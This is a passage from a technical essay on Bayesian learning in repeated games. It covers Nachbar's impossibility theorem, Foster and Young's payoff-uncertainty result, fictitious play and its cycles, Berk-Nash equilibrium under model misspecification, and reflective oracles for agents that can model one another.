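The theorem holds for any beliefs. If neither player has a weakly dominant move (one at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does), no sets satisfy all three conditions when the discount factor is below some positive threshold. For many games, no sets satisfy them at any discount factor. These are the games in which the most each player can guarantee itself with a fixed move is less than it could always get if it knew the opponent's probabilities. In matching pennies, for example, choosing a fixed side guarantees 0, while a player who knows how likely the opponent is to show heads can always get at least 1/2. Other examples are rock-paper-scissors, battle of the sexes and many coordination games.

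In the proof for matching pennies, s is any deterministic policy in the matcher's set. CS implies that the mismatcher's set contains a policy that always shows the opposite side of the coin from s, which Nachbar calls the evil twin of s. Learnability implies that a matcher following s against the twin comes to predict the twin's moves. The matcher then expects to lose by following s when it could win by matching those moves, so s is not optimal for its belief. The same argument applies to every deterministic policy in the matcher's set, so consistency fails.

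Randomising does not avoid the problem. A randomising policy is optimal only if every move it might make is optimal, so the set would also contain an optimal deterministic policy, which the argument has already excluded. Accepting small losses does not avoid the problem either. If a randomising policy is within ε of optimal, the associated deterministic policy is within ε/((1 − γ)q) of optimal, where q is the fixed probability in CS. With γ = 0.9 and q = 0.4, that is 25ε. Following s against its twin falls short of optimal by more than some fixed amount, so the argument still works when ε is small enough. Nachbar's 1997 paper had largely left open whether players who both randomise and accept small losses could avoid the problem.

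His earlier paper gives a small example of what can go wrong. In matching pennies, each player gives positive weight to three policies for the other: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin. The best reply is to pick a side for the first round and then respond to whichever side the opponent showed, but that policy is not among the three. Suppose both players open with heads. The matcher now expects more heads and stays with heads, while the mismatcher switches to tails. In round 2 the matcher sees tails after heads, which leaves only the fair coin among its models. Against a fair coin both sides are equally good, so it can keep showing heads. If it does, the mismatcher predicts it perfectly and the matcher loses every round from then on, though it always expects to win the next one with probability one half.

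According to the published abstract of Nachbar (1997), when players' beliefs satisfy neutrality, an earlier version of CS, each player chooses a strategy that its opponent was certain it would not play. In a sense, each player takes the other to be less sophisticated than itself. AIXI is an extreme example, since its own policy is incomputable but it assumes that everything it meets is computable or close to it.

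### Which condition to give up

In some games, the theorem does not rule out meeting all three conditions together. The prisoner's dilemma is one of them, because defection is dominant in a single round. An impatient player who always defects is playing a best reply to any belief, so it easily satisfies consistency. The theorem does not apply to patient players, because a player can guarantee a payoff of exactly 1 with a fixed move, and knowing the opponent's probabilities does not raise that guarantee. The failure of the class with tit for tat is therefore a different problem from the one Nachbar's theorem identifies.

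In games to which the theorem does apply, one option is to give up learnability, as in fictitious play, the rule of tallying the opponent's past moves. Nachbar notes that this rule is equivalent to Bayesian learning by an impatient player who believes that the opponent tosses a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. The player could learn to predict any such coin, but both players respond to what they see, so neither behaves like one. This does little harm in matching pennies, where the long-run frequencies and the players' forecasts both approach one half, although neither player randomises. In some games with more moves or more players, the forecasts never settle, and play cycles in a pattern that an outside observer can easily see but the players never notice.

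Nachbar would rather give up CS than consistency or learnability. His definition of CS ignores payoffs, and he grants that a prudent player might have good reason to leave out some of the simple variations. But he had no theory of which ones to exclude and left that for future work. The class of policies πₜ in the prisoner's dilemma makes such an exclusion, since it has no policy that keeps cooperating with a permanent defector. Such exclusions must suit the game, and if the players have to agree on them beforehand, they have already settled part of what they were supposed to learn.

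Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects instead to Nachbar's learnability requirement. Nachbar requires players to learn whatever path the policies in their sets could produce. Norman shows that, to converge to approximate Nash equilibrium, they need to learn only the paths that optimal play produces. In one of his examples, the players do well only if they choose different sides of a coin. If one player always shows heads, its evil twin also always shows heads, and both earn nothing. Two players who optimise and predict each other correctly would never stay on this path, so a player doesn't need to be able to learn it.

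This weaker kind of learnability fails only if the twin is also optimising. Norman calls such an opponent an evil genius. In matching pennies, a mismatcher who exploits a predictable matcher is optimising, so the conflict remains. Many coordination games avoid this conflict, and Norman gives two positive examples for them, one in which players have bounded memory and a uniform prior, and one in which they believe in strict reciprocity.

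This is a substantial reply for games in which the players share an interest in being predictable. It is less useful for finding a single prior for all games, because it doesn't cover games in which every equilibrium requires randomising.

### Players who do not know each other's exact payoffs

Nachbar's theorem leaves open the possibility that a suitably chosen prior succeeds if it violates CS. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young 2012, first published in 2001) rules this out for games close to matching pennies when there is a little uncertainty about payoffs. The result puts no conditions on the players' priors and does not even require the players to be Bayesian.

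Before play begins, a random draw adds a small error to each payoff. The errors are independent and come from a continuous distribution on an interval of width λ. Both players know this distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs. They then play the resulting game forever, with the same payoffs in every round, and see all the moves.

Suppose the matcher's reward is 1.02 for winning with heads, 0.97 for winning with tails, and 0 for losing. If it cares only about the current round, it is indifferent between the two sides only if it expects heads with a probability of exactly 0.97/1.99, or about 0.487. Its forecast depends only on the history, because the other player has never seen its payoffs and so they are not evidence of what that player will do. Only finitely many histories are possible after any given number of rounds, so there are only countably many forecasts it could ever make.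 If its payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that any of these forecasts makes it indifferent is zero.

With probability one, then, each player picks a definite side in every round. To predict that choice well, the other player must be nearly certain of it, and will then pick a definite side in reply. But whichever sides they pick, one of them would have done better by switching, so at least one must have forecast badly. James Jordan used this argument in 1993 to show that short-sighted players cannot learn to play mixed equilibria. Foster and Young extend it to patient players.

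Their theorem starts from any finite two-player zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives each move a positive probability. The players are perfectly rational and can have any discount factors below 1 and any rules for forecasting from observed moves. If λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs, with probability one, some player never learns to predict the other and play fails to come close to Nash equilibrium. A player learns to predict if the average squared error in its forecasts of the other's next-move probabilities tends to zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed. The forecasting rules are fixed before the payoffs are drawn. One could choose beliefs that happen to work for a particular pair of payoff tables, but no choice of beliefs works for more than a negligible set of tables.

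Patient players are harder to deal with because they might follow complicated conditional plans without randomising, and these plans can be predictable for a time. Foster and Young suppose that both players learn to predict, and consider a long stretch of rounds in which the players' forecasts are almost always accurate. Because their interests are almost exactly opposed, neither player can then expect much more than it could get by tossing a coin. If one player were nearly certain to make a particular move, the other could exploit this and expect more, so both must randomise throughout the stretch. This requires each player to be exactly indifferent, for instance, between playing heads throughout and playing tails throughout. Foster and Young show that, with the other features of the payoff table held fixed, at most one value of a certain payoff component can produce this indifference, so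 it has probability zero.

The result also applies to games that don't resemble matching pennies. If the errors are normally distributed, there is always a positive probability that they are large enough to turn a given finite game with at least two moves per player into one where learning fails. This doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer, because their grain of truth premise fails for almost every draw in the theorem's games.

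A defender of Bayesian learning can dispute Foster and Young's standard of prediction. A matcher might forecast heads with probability one half because about half of the possible mismatchers would show heads after this history. The actual mismatcher, given its payoffs, is certain to show one side. Foster and Young therefore count the forecast as an error, although it is right on average over the opponents the matcher might be facing. Nachbar remarks that predicting the actual opponent can be too strict a test in models of this kind. The appropriate test is whether the player learns to predict the policy that assigns behaviour to each possible set of payoffs. Foster and Young also point out that an outside observer may see the frequencies of play approach those of a Nash equilibrium. Norman cites positive results by Jordan and by Yaw Nyarko for players whose priors about each other's payoffs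 are suitably related.

Exact rationality is also open to question. With the payoffs above, a matcher who faces a fair coin expects 0.51 from heads and 0.485 from tails, so it loses only 0.0125 per round by tossing a coin itself. If both players accept losses of that size and toss coins, they can predict each other's probabilities perfectly. The theorem gives them no reason to settle on coins, but it does not rule this out once they accept such small losses. Nachbar's theorem, however, still applies when players accept small losses, as long as CS and learnability hold.

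Foster and Young's last step also depends on the continuous distribution of payoffs. In the theory of mixture agents, the games are usually computable, and there are only countably many computable payoff tables. If a prior gives each table a positive probability, exact ties can have positive probability too, and then the step fails. The agents would still need beliefs that produce the right ties and agree on how the others will act when ties occur, and reflective oracles provide such beliefs.

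## What happens when the other learner is missing from the prior

An agent that runs on a real computer can consider only a small class of models, which rarely includes another learning agent. In the simplest case, the agent holds the belief behind fictitious play, that the other agent's moves are independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution.

### Counting past moves

Suppose the other player has k moves and makes move z with probability p_z in every round. There is a continuum of such models, so the prior has to be a density instead of a list of weights. A convenient choice is the Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

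p₁^(α₁−1) · … · p_k^(α_k−1)

for some positive numbers α₁, …, α_k. A record in which move z occurs K_z times has probability p₁^K₁ · … · p_k^K_k. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, and the product is another Dirichlet density with α_z + K_z in place of α_z. As Ozdaglar (2005), in *Lecture 10*, shows, averaging p_z over this posterior gives the forecast

P(next move is z) = (α_z + K_z) / Σ_w (α_w + K_w)

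This is the tally used in fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, with the α's as initial weights.

Brown's rule is greedy, since it maximises the expected reward of the current round only. Under this model, greed is optimal at any discount factor, because the agent believes that its actions don't affect the other's later moves, and it sees the other's move whatever it does. Its choice therefore affects neither later rewards nor what it learns. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) point out in *Learning Mixed Equilibria* that the agent would have a reason to experiment if its own action determined how much it saw.

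An agent that believes the other player doesn't respond to its actions does poorly against one that does. In the prisoner's dilemma, it defects against tit for tat in every round, however patient it is. It earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, when it could have earned 3 per round. Because tit for tat defects in reply, the agent's forecasts become almost perfect, and the history of play gives it no evidence against its model.

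A patient opponent can also steer an agent of this kind. Fudenberg and Kreps give the following game, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Row 2 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Row 2 is always better for the row player in a single round. If the row player plays row 2 throughout, a column player who counts past moves settles on column 1, and the row player earns 2. If the row player plays row 1 throughout, the column player learns to expect this and switches to column 2. The row player then earns 3, and the column player earns 2 instead of 1. A row player who, like the column player, believed its opponent's moves came from a fixed distribution would never try playing row 1.

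### Two learners who always miss each other

Fudenberg and Kreps use a version of the battle of the sexes to show how badly two such learners can do. They can do as badly in a simpler game, where each player chooses A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Each starts with a weight of 1 on the other choosing A and √2 on the other choosing B.

| Round | Weight on A | Weight on B | Estimated chance of A | Both choose | Payoff to each |
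|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.41 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.41 | 0.45 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.41 | 0.55 | B | 0 |

In round 1 each player expects B and chooses A. Seeing A makes each expect A, so both switch to B, and the alternation never ends. The weight on A minus the weight on B alternates between −0.41 and 0.59, so there is never a tie that might lead them to choose differently. Their estimates converge to one half, the game's mixed equilibrium. Although they earn 0 in every round, each always expects to do slightly better than two players tossing coins, who would succeed in half the rounds.

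On-policy value convergence, which a grain of truth guarantees, therefore fails completely. Fudenberg and Kreps doubt that people would overlook such an obvious pattern, but the agents overlook it because no model in their class contains any pattern.

Adding the missing model helps if one player does it, but not if both do. Suppose one player moves 1% of its prior to the hypothesis that the other alternates, starting with A. After three rounds this hypothesis has a weight of 11.5%, just enough for the player to think the other is more likely to choose B than A in round 4. The player chooses A, the other chooses B, and both earn 1. They match again in round 5, which refutes the hypothesis, but their tallies now differ, and from round 6 on they choose differently every time. If both players make the same addition, both choose A in round 4, drop the hypothesis, and go on matching forever, because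 two identical deterministic mixture agents in a symmetric game always make the same move, whatever their model class.

*Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Sela and Herreiner, 1997) proves that, in games with two moves each, the deadlock between players who count everything requires a rare coincidence. Players who always make the same move as each other see the same sequence of moves, so their estimates approach the same number. To keep switching, each player's estimate must also stay near that player's indifference point. If the two players have different indifference points, one of them eventually stops switching, and they coordinate and then have no reason to change. Even if the points are the same, the deadlock needs an irrational number among the payoffs or weights. Otherwise ties occur, and players who break ties at random eventually make different moves.

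With limited memory, the failure depends much less on coincidence. Suppose two players want to meet. One earns 3 at the café and 1 at the park, the other earns 1 at the café and 3 at the park, and both earn 0 if they miss each other. Each uses the last three rounds to estimate how often the other goes to each place. With suitable starting beliefs, each goes to its own favourite place for three rounds and becomes certain that the other will never give way. Both then give way in the same round and miss each other again. After seeing one concession in three rounds, each returns to its favourite, and the cycle repeats. Small changes to the payoffs do not break this cycle.

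### Shapley's cycle and the games that converge

In the examples so far the estimates at least converge, but in a game Lloyd Shapley published in 1964 they do not. With its moves relabelled, the game is rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1 and a draw or a loss scores 0. A fictitious player always chooses the move that beats the other's most frequent move so far.

Suppose one player is playing rock and the other scissors. The loser's tally of rocks grows until the loser switches to paper, which beats rock. The other player, now losing, eventually switches to scissors. Play passes through all six combinations that are not draws and then starts again. Each run of one combination has to outweigh a longer history than the run before. Apart from rounding, a run is as long as the previous run and the run three back combined, so runs grow by a factor of about 1.47 and each full cycle takes about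 ten times as long as the last. The frequencies of the moves therefore never settle. The players earn 1 between them in every round, which is more than in equilibrium, where they would randomise evenly, draw a third of the time and earn 2/3 between them on average.

If a draw pays each player 1/2, the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, and the estimates do converge. Berger (2006) reviews the main results. Julia Robinson proved convergence for zero-sum games in 1951, and Koichi Miyasawa extended it to games with two players and two moves each, provided ties are broken suitably. Later authors added other classes, including games in which all players have the same payoffs. Berger returns to Brown's original procedure, in which the players update one after the other, and proves that it converges in a broad class of games where a single quantity rises whenever a player improves its own payoff.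 The order of updating also matters in the miscoordination example, because a player that sees the other's A before choosing will choose B, so the two never match.

Convergence can be extremely slow. In *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, Daskalakis and Pan study zero-sum games in which the row player wins by matching the column player's choice among n moves. If ties break unfavourably, the distance from equilibrium may shrink only as t^(−1/n). With ten moves, halving that distance takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

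Convergent estimates also do not determine what the players do in any given round. Fudenberg and Kreps therefore require behaviour itself to converge, and achieve this by adding a small private shock to each player's payoffs in every round. Because a player's move depends on a shock its opponent cannot see, the move is random from the opponent's point of view. In two-by-two games whose only equilibrium is mixed, such as matching pennies, learning close to fictitious play then converges to that equilibrium with probability one. Foster and Young also use random payoffs, but draw them once and keep them fixed.

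### Where the posterior goes when every model is wrong

Robert Berk described in 1966 how Bayesian updating behaves on independent data when no model is true. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, sketch the reasoning for two models. Each observation multiplies the odds between the models by the ratio of the probabilities the two models assigned to it. The log odds are therefore a sum over rounds, and by the law of large numbers their average change per round approaches the difference between the models' relative entropies from the truth. Unless that difference is zero, the odds grow exponentially in favour of the model with the smaller relative entropy.

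Suppose an opponent in matching pennies shows heads with probability 0.7, and the agent has two models, which assign heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. Both are off by 0.2, but the relative entropy is 0.082 for the first model and 0.154 for the second, because the second gives tails a probability of only 0.1 when the true probability is 0.3. After 100 rounds, the odds typically favour the first model by about 1,260 to 1, so the agent is practically certain, and wrong, that the opponent plays heads half the time.

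Its forecasts are still about as good as the class allows. For a model θ with prior weight w and relative entropy K per round, the dominance argument now gives

E[d₁ + … + dₜ] ≤ ln(1/w) + K · t

When θ is true, K is zero and the earlier bound applies. Otherwise, the agent may keep making errors of average size K forever.

The posterior may never settle if two models are equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent has two models that put the probability of heads at 0.3 and 0.7. The log posterior odds then follow a random walk, and the agent drifts indefinitely between near certainty in one model and near certainty in the other.

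### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Berk's data came from a fixed source. An agent among other agents partly produces its own data, so which model is nearest may depend on what the agent does, and what it does depends on which model it believes. Esponda and Pouzo define the points at which this loop can rest. Let σ be the players' strategies, and let σ(x) be the probability with which a given player takes action x. The distance of its model θ from the truth is

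K(σ, θ) = Σ_x σ(x) · D(Q_σ(· | x), Q_θ(· | x))

Here Q_σ is the true distribution of what the player sees after action x, Q_θ is the model's distribution, and D is relative entropy. The strategies form a Berk-Nash equilibrium if each player's strategy is optimal for some belief that puts all its weight on models that minimise K(σ, θ). Actions the player never takes do not affect K, so only the model class restricts beliefs about them. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium if each player has at least one model that gives positive probability to everything that can happen.

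Their example of a buyer who misunderstands a seller shows what the definition adds. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the goods are worth between 0 and 100 to the seller, with all values equally likely, and 25 more than that to the buyer. The buyer names a price, and the seller accepts if the goods are worth no more than that to the seller. The seller therefore accepts a low price only for poor goods, and a buyer who understood this would offer 25. This buyer's models all treat the quality of the goods as unrelated to the seller's decision.

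If the buyer learns the value of all goods, including those it fails to buy, it correctly estimates the average at 75 and offers 37.50, which is too much. If it learns only the value of the goods it buys, it offers too little, and the equilibrium price is about 16.70. The goods it gets at that price are worth about 33.30 to it on average, and half of that is the best offer under its model. A higher price would bring better goods, but in both cases the buyer has no model in which price affects quality.

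If every player's class contains the true distribution at σ, and the data identify a single distribution even for actions not taken, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Without the condition on untaken actions, it is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which beliefs need to be right only about what the players observe. Players who use fictitious play believe that their opponents' actions come from a fixed distribution. This belief is true once everyone's strategy has stopped changing, so their only Berk-Nash equilibria are Nash equilibria. It is wrong only while strategies are still changing, which they do forever in Shapley's game.

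### When learning reaches it

Esponda and Pouzo's main theorem is that if players with slightly perturbed payoffs maximise current reward and their behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee convergence. Players whose mistakes vanish over time can reach every such equilibrium from a suitable prior, but exact optimisers cannot. The players also believe that their environment is stationary, so the result does not extend to patient agents facing opponents who respond to past moves, such as tit for tat.

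Behaviour may fail to settle even with one learner. In another of their examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10, and sells on average 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. All its models understate how quickly demand falls as the price rises. While it charges 2, its best-fitting model predicts that it would sell 10 units at the high price, for revenue of 100 instead of 68, so it raises the price. It then sells only 2 units, for revenue of 20, and every model that fits predicts revenue of at least 53 at the low price, so it lowers the price again. In the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, the seller picks its price at random each round, charging 2 with probability 35/36.

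*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) cites a 2021 theorem by Fudenberg and colleagues that narrows the possible long-run outcomes to uniform Berk-Nash equilibria, in which the action is optimal under every nearest model. When several models are equally near, the posterior keeps shifting between them, so an action lasts only if it is optimal under all of them. The 2026 paper studies cases in which the feedback between beliefs, actions and evidence prevents convergence.

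Stronger results exist for particular settings. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) models a society of short-lived members that is certain of a wrong value for one quantity and learns about another. With probability one, the society's beliefs converge to those of a locally stable Berk-Nash equilibrium. Each such equilibrium has a positive chance of being the limit, and that chance is close to one if the prior is concentrated enough around it. The prior thus selects the outcome, as it did for the players who cooperated until a fixed time.

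A wrong model can also be an advantage in a game. In Fudenberg and Kreps's table, a row player who mistakenly thought row 1 had a higher payoff would always play it and end up with 3 against an opponent using fictitious play, while a greedy player who knew its own payoffs would get 2. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) compares the payoffs that agents with different models actually receive in equilibrium to study which misspecifications can persist in a population.

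All these learners act as if one of their models were true. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) considers players who hold a set of models but rank their actions allowing for the possibility that all of them are wrong. An ordinary mixture agent doesn't allow for this, and after long experience it can become more certain of the wrong model closest to the truth.

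## Model classes that include their own Bayesian agents

A player could try to predict its opponent by running the opponent's program. If both players do this, neither ever moves, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on forever. More computing power does not remove the problem. A player with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether an ordinary program will ever stop, could predict any ordinary program, but not every opponent that also has a halting oracle.

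Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced a device that such players can share. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that may themselves consult the oracle, and it avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random. The aim was to treat players like any other physical object, instead of starting with a list of players as game theory does. With a reflective oracle, an agent can treat its opponents as an ordinary part of the environment even when they reason as well as it does.

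### What the oracle answers

A query consists of a program T, an input x, and a threshold p, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. The program may toss coins and consult the oracle, and its output should be 0 or 1. In a game with two moves, the input is the history and the output is the next move. The query is, roughly, the question of whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p.

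When T is certain to finish, the oracle must answer 1 if the probability is above p and 0 if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer and may choose at random. Repeated answers to the same query are independent, like separate tosses of one coin.

This freedom at the boundary makes the oracle possible. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely to output 1 than 0, with an answer of 1 meaning yes, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. (A program can refer to itself in a query because a standard construction gives it its own code.) Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1 when the threshold is 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If 1 − a were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, making 1 − a equal to 0. If 1 − a were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, making 1 − a equal to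 1. Both cases are contradictory, so a must be 1/2. The oracle then answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and either answer is allowed because the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, the same reasoning gives a = 0.3.

Several answers are correct for a program that instead outputs whatever the oracle answers about the program's own output. If the oracle always answers 1, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is just as correct, and so is tossing a fair coin. Many oracles therefore satisfy the rules, and they give different answers about programs like this one.

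Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify them in advance. Leike and colleagues therefore state the rules in a form that also covers programs that may fail to produce an output:

P(T outputs 1 on x) > p implies that the oracle answers 1

P(T outputs 0 on x) > 1 − p implies that the oracle answers 0

Suppose the program T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0 for thresholds above 0.7. Between those values, it may give either answer or randomise. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter version in which the answers switch from 1 to 0 at a single crossover point, somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, and the oracle can randomise only at that point. If a program has more than two possible outputs, each output has its own crossover point, and these points must add up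 to 1.

### Why such an oracle exists

The rules are circular because the oracle's answers depend on what programs do, and what programs do depends on the oracle's answers. The existence proof treats this as a fixed-point problem over an infinite table, which lists for every program the probability that it outputs 1, and for every query the probability that the oracle answers 1.

Any such table can be corrected as follows. The corrected answer to each query is 1 or 0, depending on how the program's entry compares with the threshold, or any value from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. Each program's corrected entry is found by looking one step ahead. If the program begins by tossing a fair coin, its corrected entry is the average of the current entries for the two ways it could continue. If it begins by consulting the oracle, the average is weighted by the table's current probabilities for the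 two answers. If it halts, its corrected entry is its output.

A table that is one of its own permitted corrections describes a reflective oracle. Ky Fan's infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists. The theorem applies because the answer can take any value from 0 to 1 when a program's probability equals the threshold, as it does for the contrary program. It would not apply if the answer had to jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

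Game theorists use fixed-point theorems of the same kind to prove that Nash equilibria exist. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game whose equilibria supply the oracle's answers to a finite set of n queries that refer only to each other. If each program makes at most B oracle calls, the game has n(2B + 1) players. Each query has a main player, whose probability of choosing 1 is the probability that the oracle answers 1. It also has B players who copy the main player's probability, so that a program can receive several independent answers, and B more players whose payoffs force the copying. The contrary program needs a game with three players.

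### Best replies from a single query

To choose between two actions α and β, an agent has to know which has the higher expected value. Suppose that values lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program E that simulates the environment once with each action and then tosses a suitably biased coin, so that overall E outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

E outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2 exactly when α is better than β. Instead of running E, the agent queries the oracle about whether this probability is above 1/2, then takes α if the answer is 1 and β if it is 0. If the two actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give any answer, but either action is optimal. An agent with more than two actions compares them in turn and keeps the better one each time.

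The environment that E simulates may contain other agents of the same kind. This doesn't cause an endless regress, because each of those agents also makes one query and acts on the answer, so no agent has to simulate another agent that is simulating it.

In a single round of matching pennies, let m be the probability that the matcher shows heads and h the probability that the mismatcher does. Heads is worth h to the matcher and tails is worth 1 − h, so its program E outputs 1 with probability (h − (1 − h) + 1)/2, which equals h. The matcher therefore in effect asks the oracle whether h is above 1/2. Likewise, the mismatcher asks whether 1 − m is above 1/2. If h were above 1/2, the matcher would always show heads, so the mismatcher would always show tails and h would be 0. If h were below 1/2, the matcher would always show tails, so the mismatcher would always show heads and h would be 1.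 So h must be 1/2, and the same argument gives m = 1/2. Both players randomise evenly, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that in any single-round game between agents of this kind, the agents' choice probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to their queries follow its rules. It also follows that for every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

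### A class that contains its own mixture

These agents know exactly what their environment is, including each other's programs, whereas a mixture agent doesn't and so needs a prior. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, applied reflective oracles to AIXI and to Solomonoff induction, the universal predictor on which AIXI is built. They regarded it as a fundamental flaw that AIXI's environments cannot contain other systems as powerful as AIXI. Their variants mix over programs that can consult a reflective oracle, and are themselves such programs.

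One earlier obstacle to building a prior over such programs was that no program can list all the computable policies and nothing else. Listing all programs is easy, but some of them can run forever without choosing a move, so they do not define policies.

The oracle removes the obstacle by turning every program into a proper policy. For any program and history, an agent can locate the crossover point by repeated halving. It queries the oracle at a threshold of 1/2, then at 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries find the point to within 1/1024. The agent then treats this point as the probability of output 1 and the remainder as the probability of output 0. A program that always finishes keeps its original probabilities. For other programs, the oracle divides the missing probability between the two outputs, and it does so consistently when one program calls another.

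The completed programs make up the reflective class of policies. The class contains every computable policy, whichever reflective oracle the agents use, and a program can list its members.

The mixture over this class must also belong to it. This is straightforward if the prior weights sum to 1 and a program can calculate them to any required accuracy, because a program with the oracle can then calculate the posterior weights and the resulting forecast. AIXI's weights are harder to handle because they sum to less than 1 and a program can only approximate them from below. The agent forecasts the next move by dividing the joint probability of the past and the next move by the probability of the past. As its estimate of the denominator rises, the quotient may fall, so the agent no longer has an approximation from below.

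Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program Q that uses its own completed probabilities as the denominator. Writing Q̄ for the completion of Q, the program outputs move a after history h with probability

Q(a | h) = Σ_π w(π) · [π(h) / Q̄(h)] · π(a | h)

where π(h) is the probability that policy π gives to the player's past moves, given the percepts it received. The program finds Q̄(h) by querying the oracle about its own code, without ever running itself. Only past moves enter Q̄(h), so each forecast depends only on earlier ones.

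For example, suppose that the prior gives a weight of 1/2 to a player who always shows heads and 1/4 to one who tosses a fair coin, with the last quarter missing. In the first round, Q outputs heads with probability 5/8 and tails with probability 1/8, and runs forever otherwise. Suppose the oracle splits the missing quarter equally, so that Q̄ gives heads a probability of 3/4. If heads comes up, Q predicts heads again with probability (1/2 + 1/16)/(3/4), which is 3/4. Q̄ therefore gives two heads in a row a probability of at least 9/16. The original weights give exactly the same figure: 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 1/4 = 9/16. In general, completion only ever adds probability, so

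Q̄(h) ≥ w(π) · π(h)

for every policy π in the class. This is the dominance property from which convergence of predictions follows. Wyeth and colleagues call a policy with this property ζ. It is a member of the reflective class, and it also serves as a belief about a player whose policy could be anything in the class.

### The best reply stays inside

A player who knows the game and uses ζ as its belief about each of the others can use the oracle to calculate the probabilities in its subjective environment to any accuracy. It can also calculate values to any accuracy by adding up the expected rewards over a finite number of rounds and bounding the rest by the remaining discount weight. For γ = 0.9, this weight is below 1% after 44 rounds.

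A sufficiently accurate calculation will show which of two actions is better, unless they are exactly equal. In that case the calculation never ends, because no finite accuracy can distinguish equality from a tiny difference. The player therefore needs the oracle again to break ties, which takes only the single query described above. The player's optimal policy is then a program with access to the oracle, so it is in the class. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor had stated a result of this kind without proof, and Leike and colleagues proved it in 2016.

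Because the oracle settles ties, this policy may randomise, and the deterministic optimal policies typically lie outside the reflective class.

The grain of truth property follows because each player's belief ζ gives positive weight to every policy in the reflective class, and the class contains an optimal reply to that belief. In the prisoner's dilemma, with tit for tat added to the policies πₜ, the best reply to the enlarged class was always outside it. In the reflective class, the best reply is a program that uses the oracle, and the class already contains all such programs.

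Leike and colleagues' result concerns environments instead of policies. Their class contains every environment that a program with the oracle can compute, completed in the same way. This includes any computable game whose other players are Bayesian agents over the class, so an agent's prior gives that game positive weight even if the agent has never been told that other players exist.

### Equilibria and convergence in known games

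If the players know each other's programs, reflective oracles extend the single-round result to games of any length. Leike and colleagues prove that every computable game has a set of programs that are all optimal replies to each other. The programs are optimal even after histories that never occur, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect, which means no player relies on a threat that it would not be optimal to carry out. Wyeth and colleagues construct the equilibrium by giving each player a program that takes the code of all the players, including its own, and builds a best reply to the others. This is an existence result and involves no learning.

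Leike and colleagues also claimed that Bayesian players over their class would learn to play approximate equilibria in known repeated games, as an immediate consequence of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper had neither fully formulated nor proved this claim. It had concentrated on unknown games, where players use Thompson sampling instead of a Bayes-optimal policy, and had never explicitly constructed the class of policies the theorem requires.

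The later paper constructs the class and shows that players satisfy the theorem's premises if they hold the belief ζ about each of the others and use the oracle to break ties. Their play therefore approaches that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. Because ζ covers every policy in the class, rational or not, no player has to know how the others reason, whereas the 2016 paper required each player to know that the others are Bayesian.

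The conclusion is also more careful than that of Leike and colleagues, who had written that each player's policy would eventually be an ε-best response. The theorem concerns only the players' behaviour, which can match equilibrium behaviour even when their policies are far from best responses, as with the two players who follow suspicious tit for tat.

These players do not assume equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who has seen its opponent usually choose rock will choose paper, whereas an equilibrium player would keep randomising evenly. The reflective class includes all computable opponents, so a player with the belief ζ learns to exploit a predictable one. It comes to randomise only against an opponent it cannot exploit.

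Wyeth and colleagues also had to fix how the 2016 paper handled actions. That paper allowed only programs with outputs 0 and 1, and coded larger sets of actions as strings of bits. The later paper uses one oracle that identifies which set of actions a query concerns and completes the program's probabilities over that set. If players with different actions each had their own oracle, the oracles would have to answer questions about each other consistently.

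### Searching for an oracle

The fixed-point proof doesn't show how to find a reflective oracle, and it left open how far from computable the oracle might be. Leike and colleagues showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, using an algorithm that builds it in stages.

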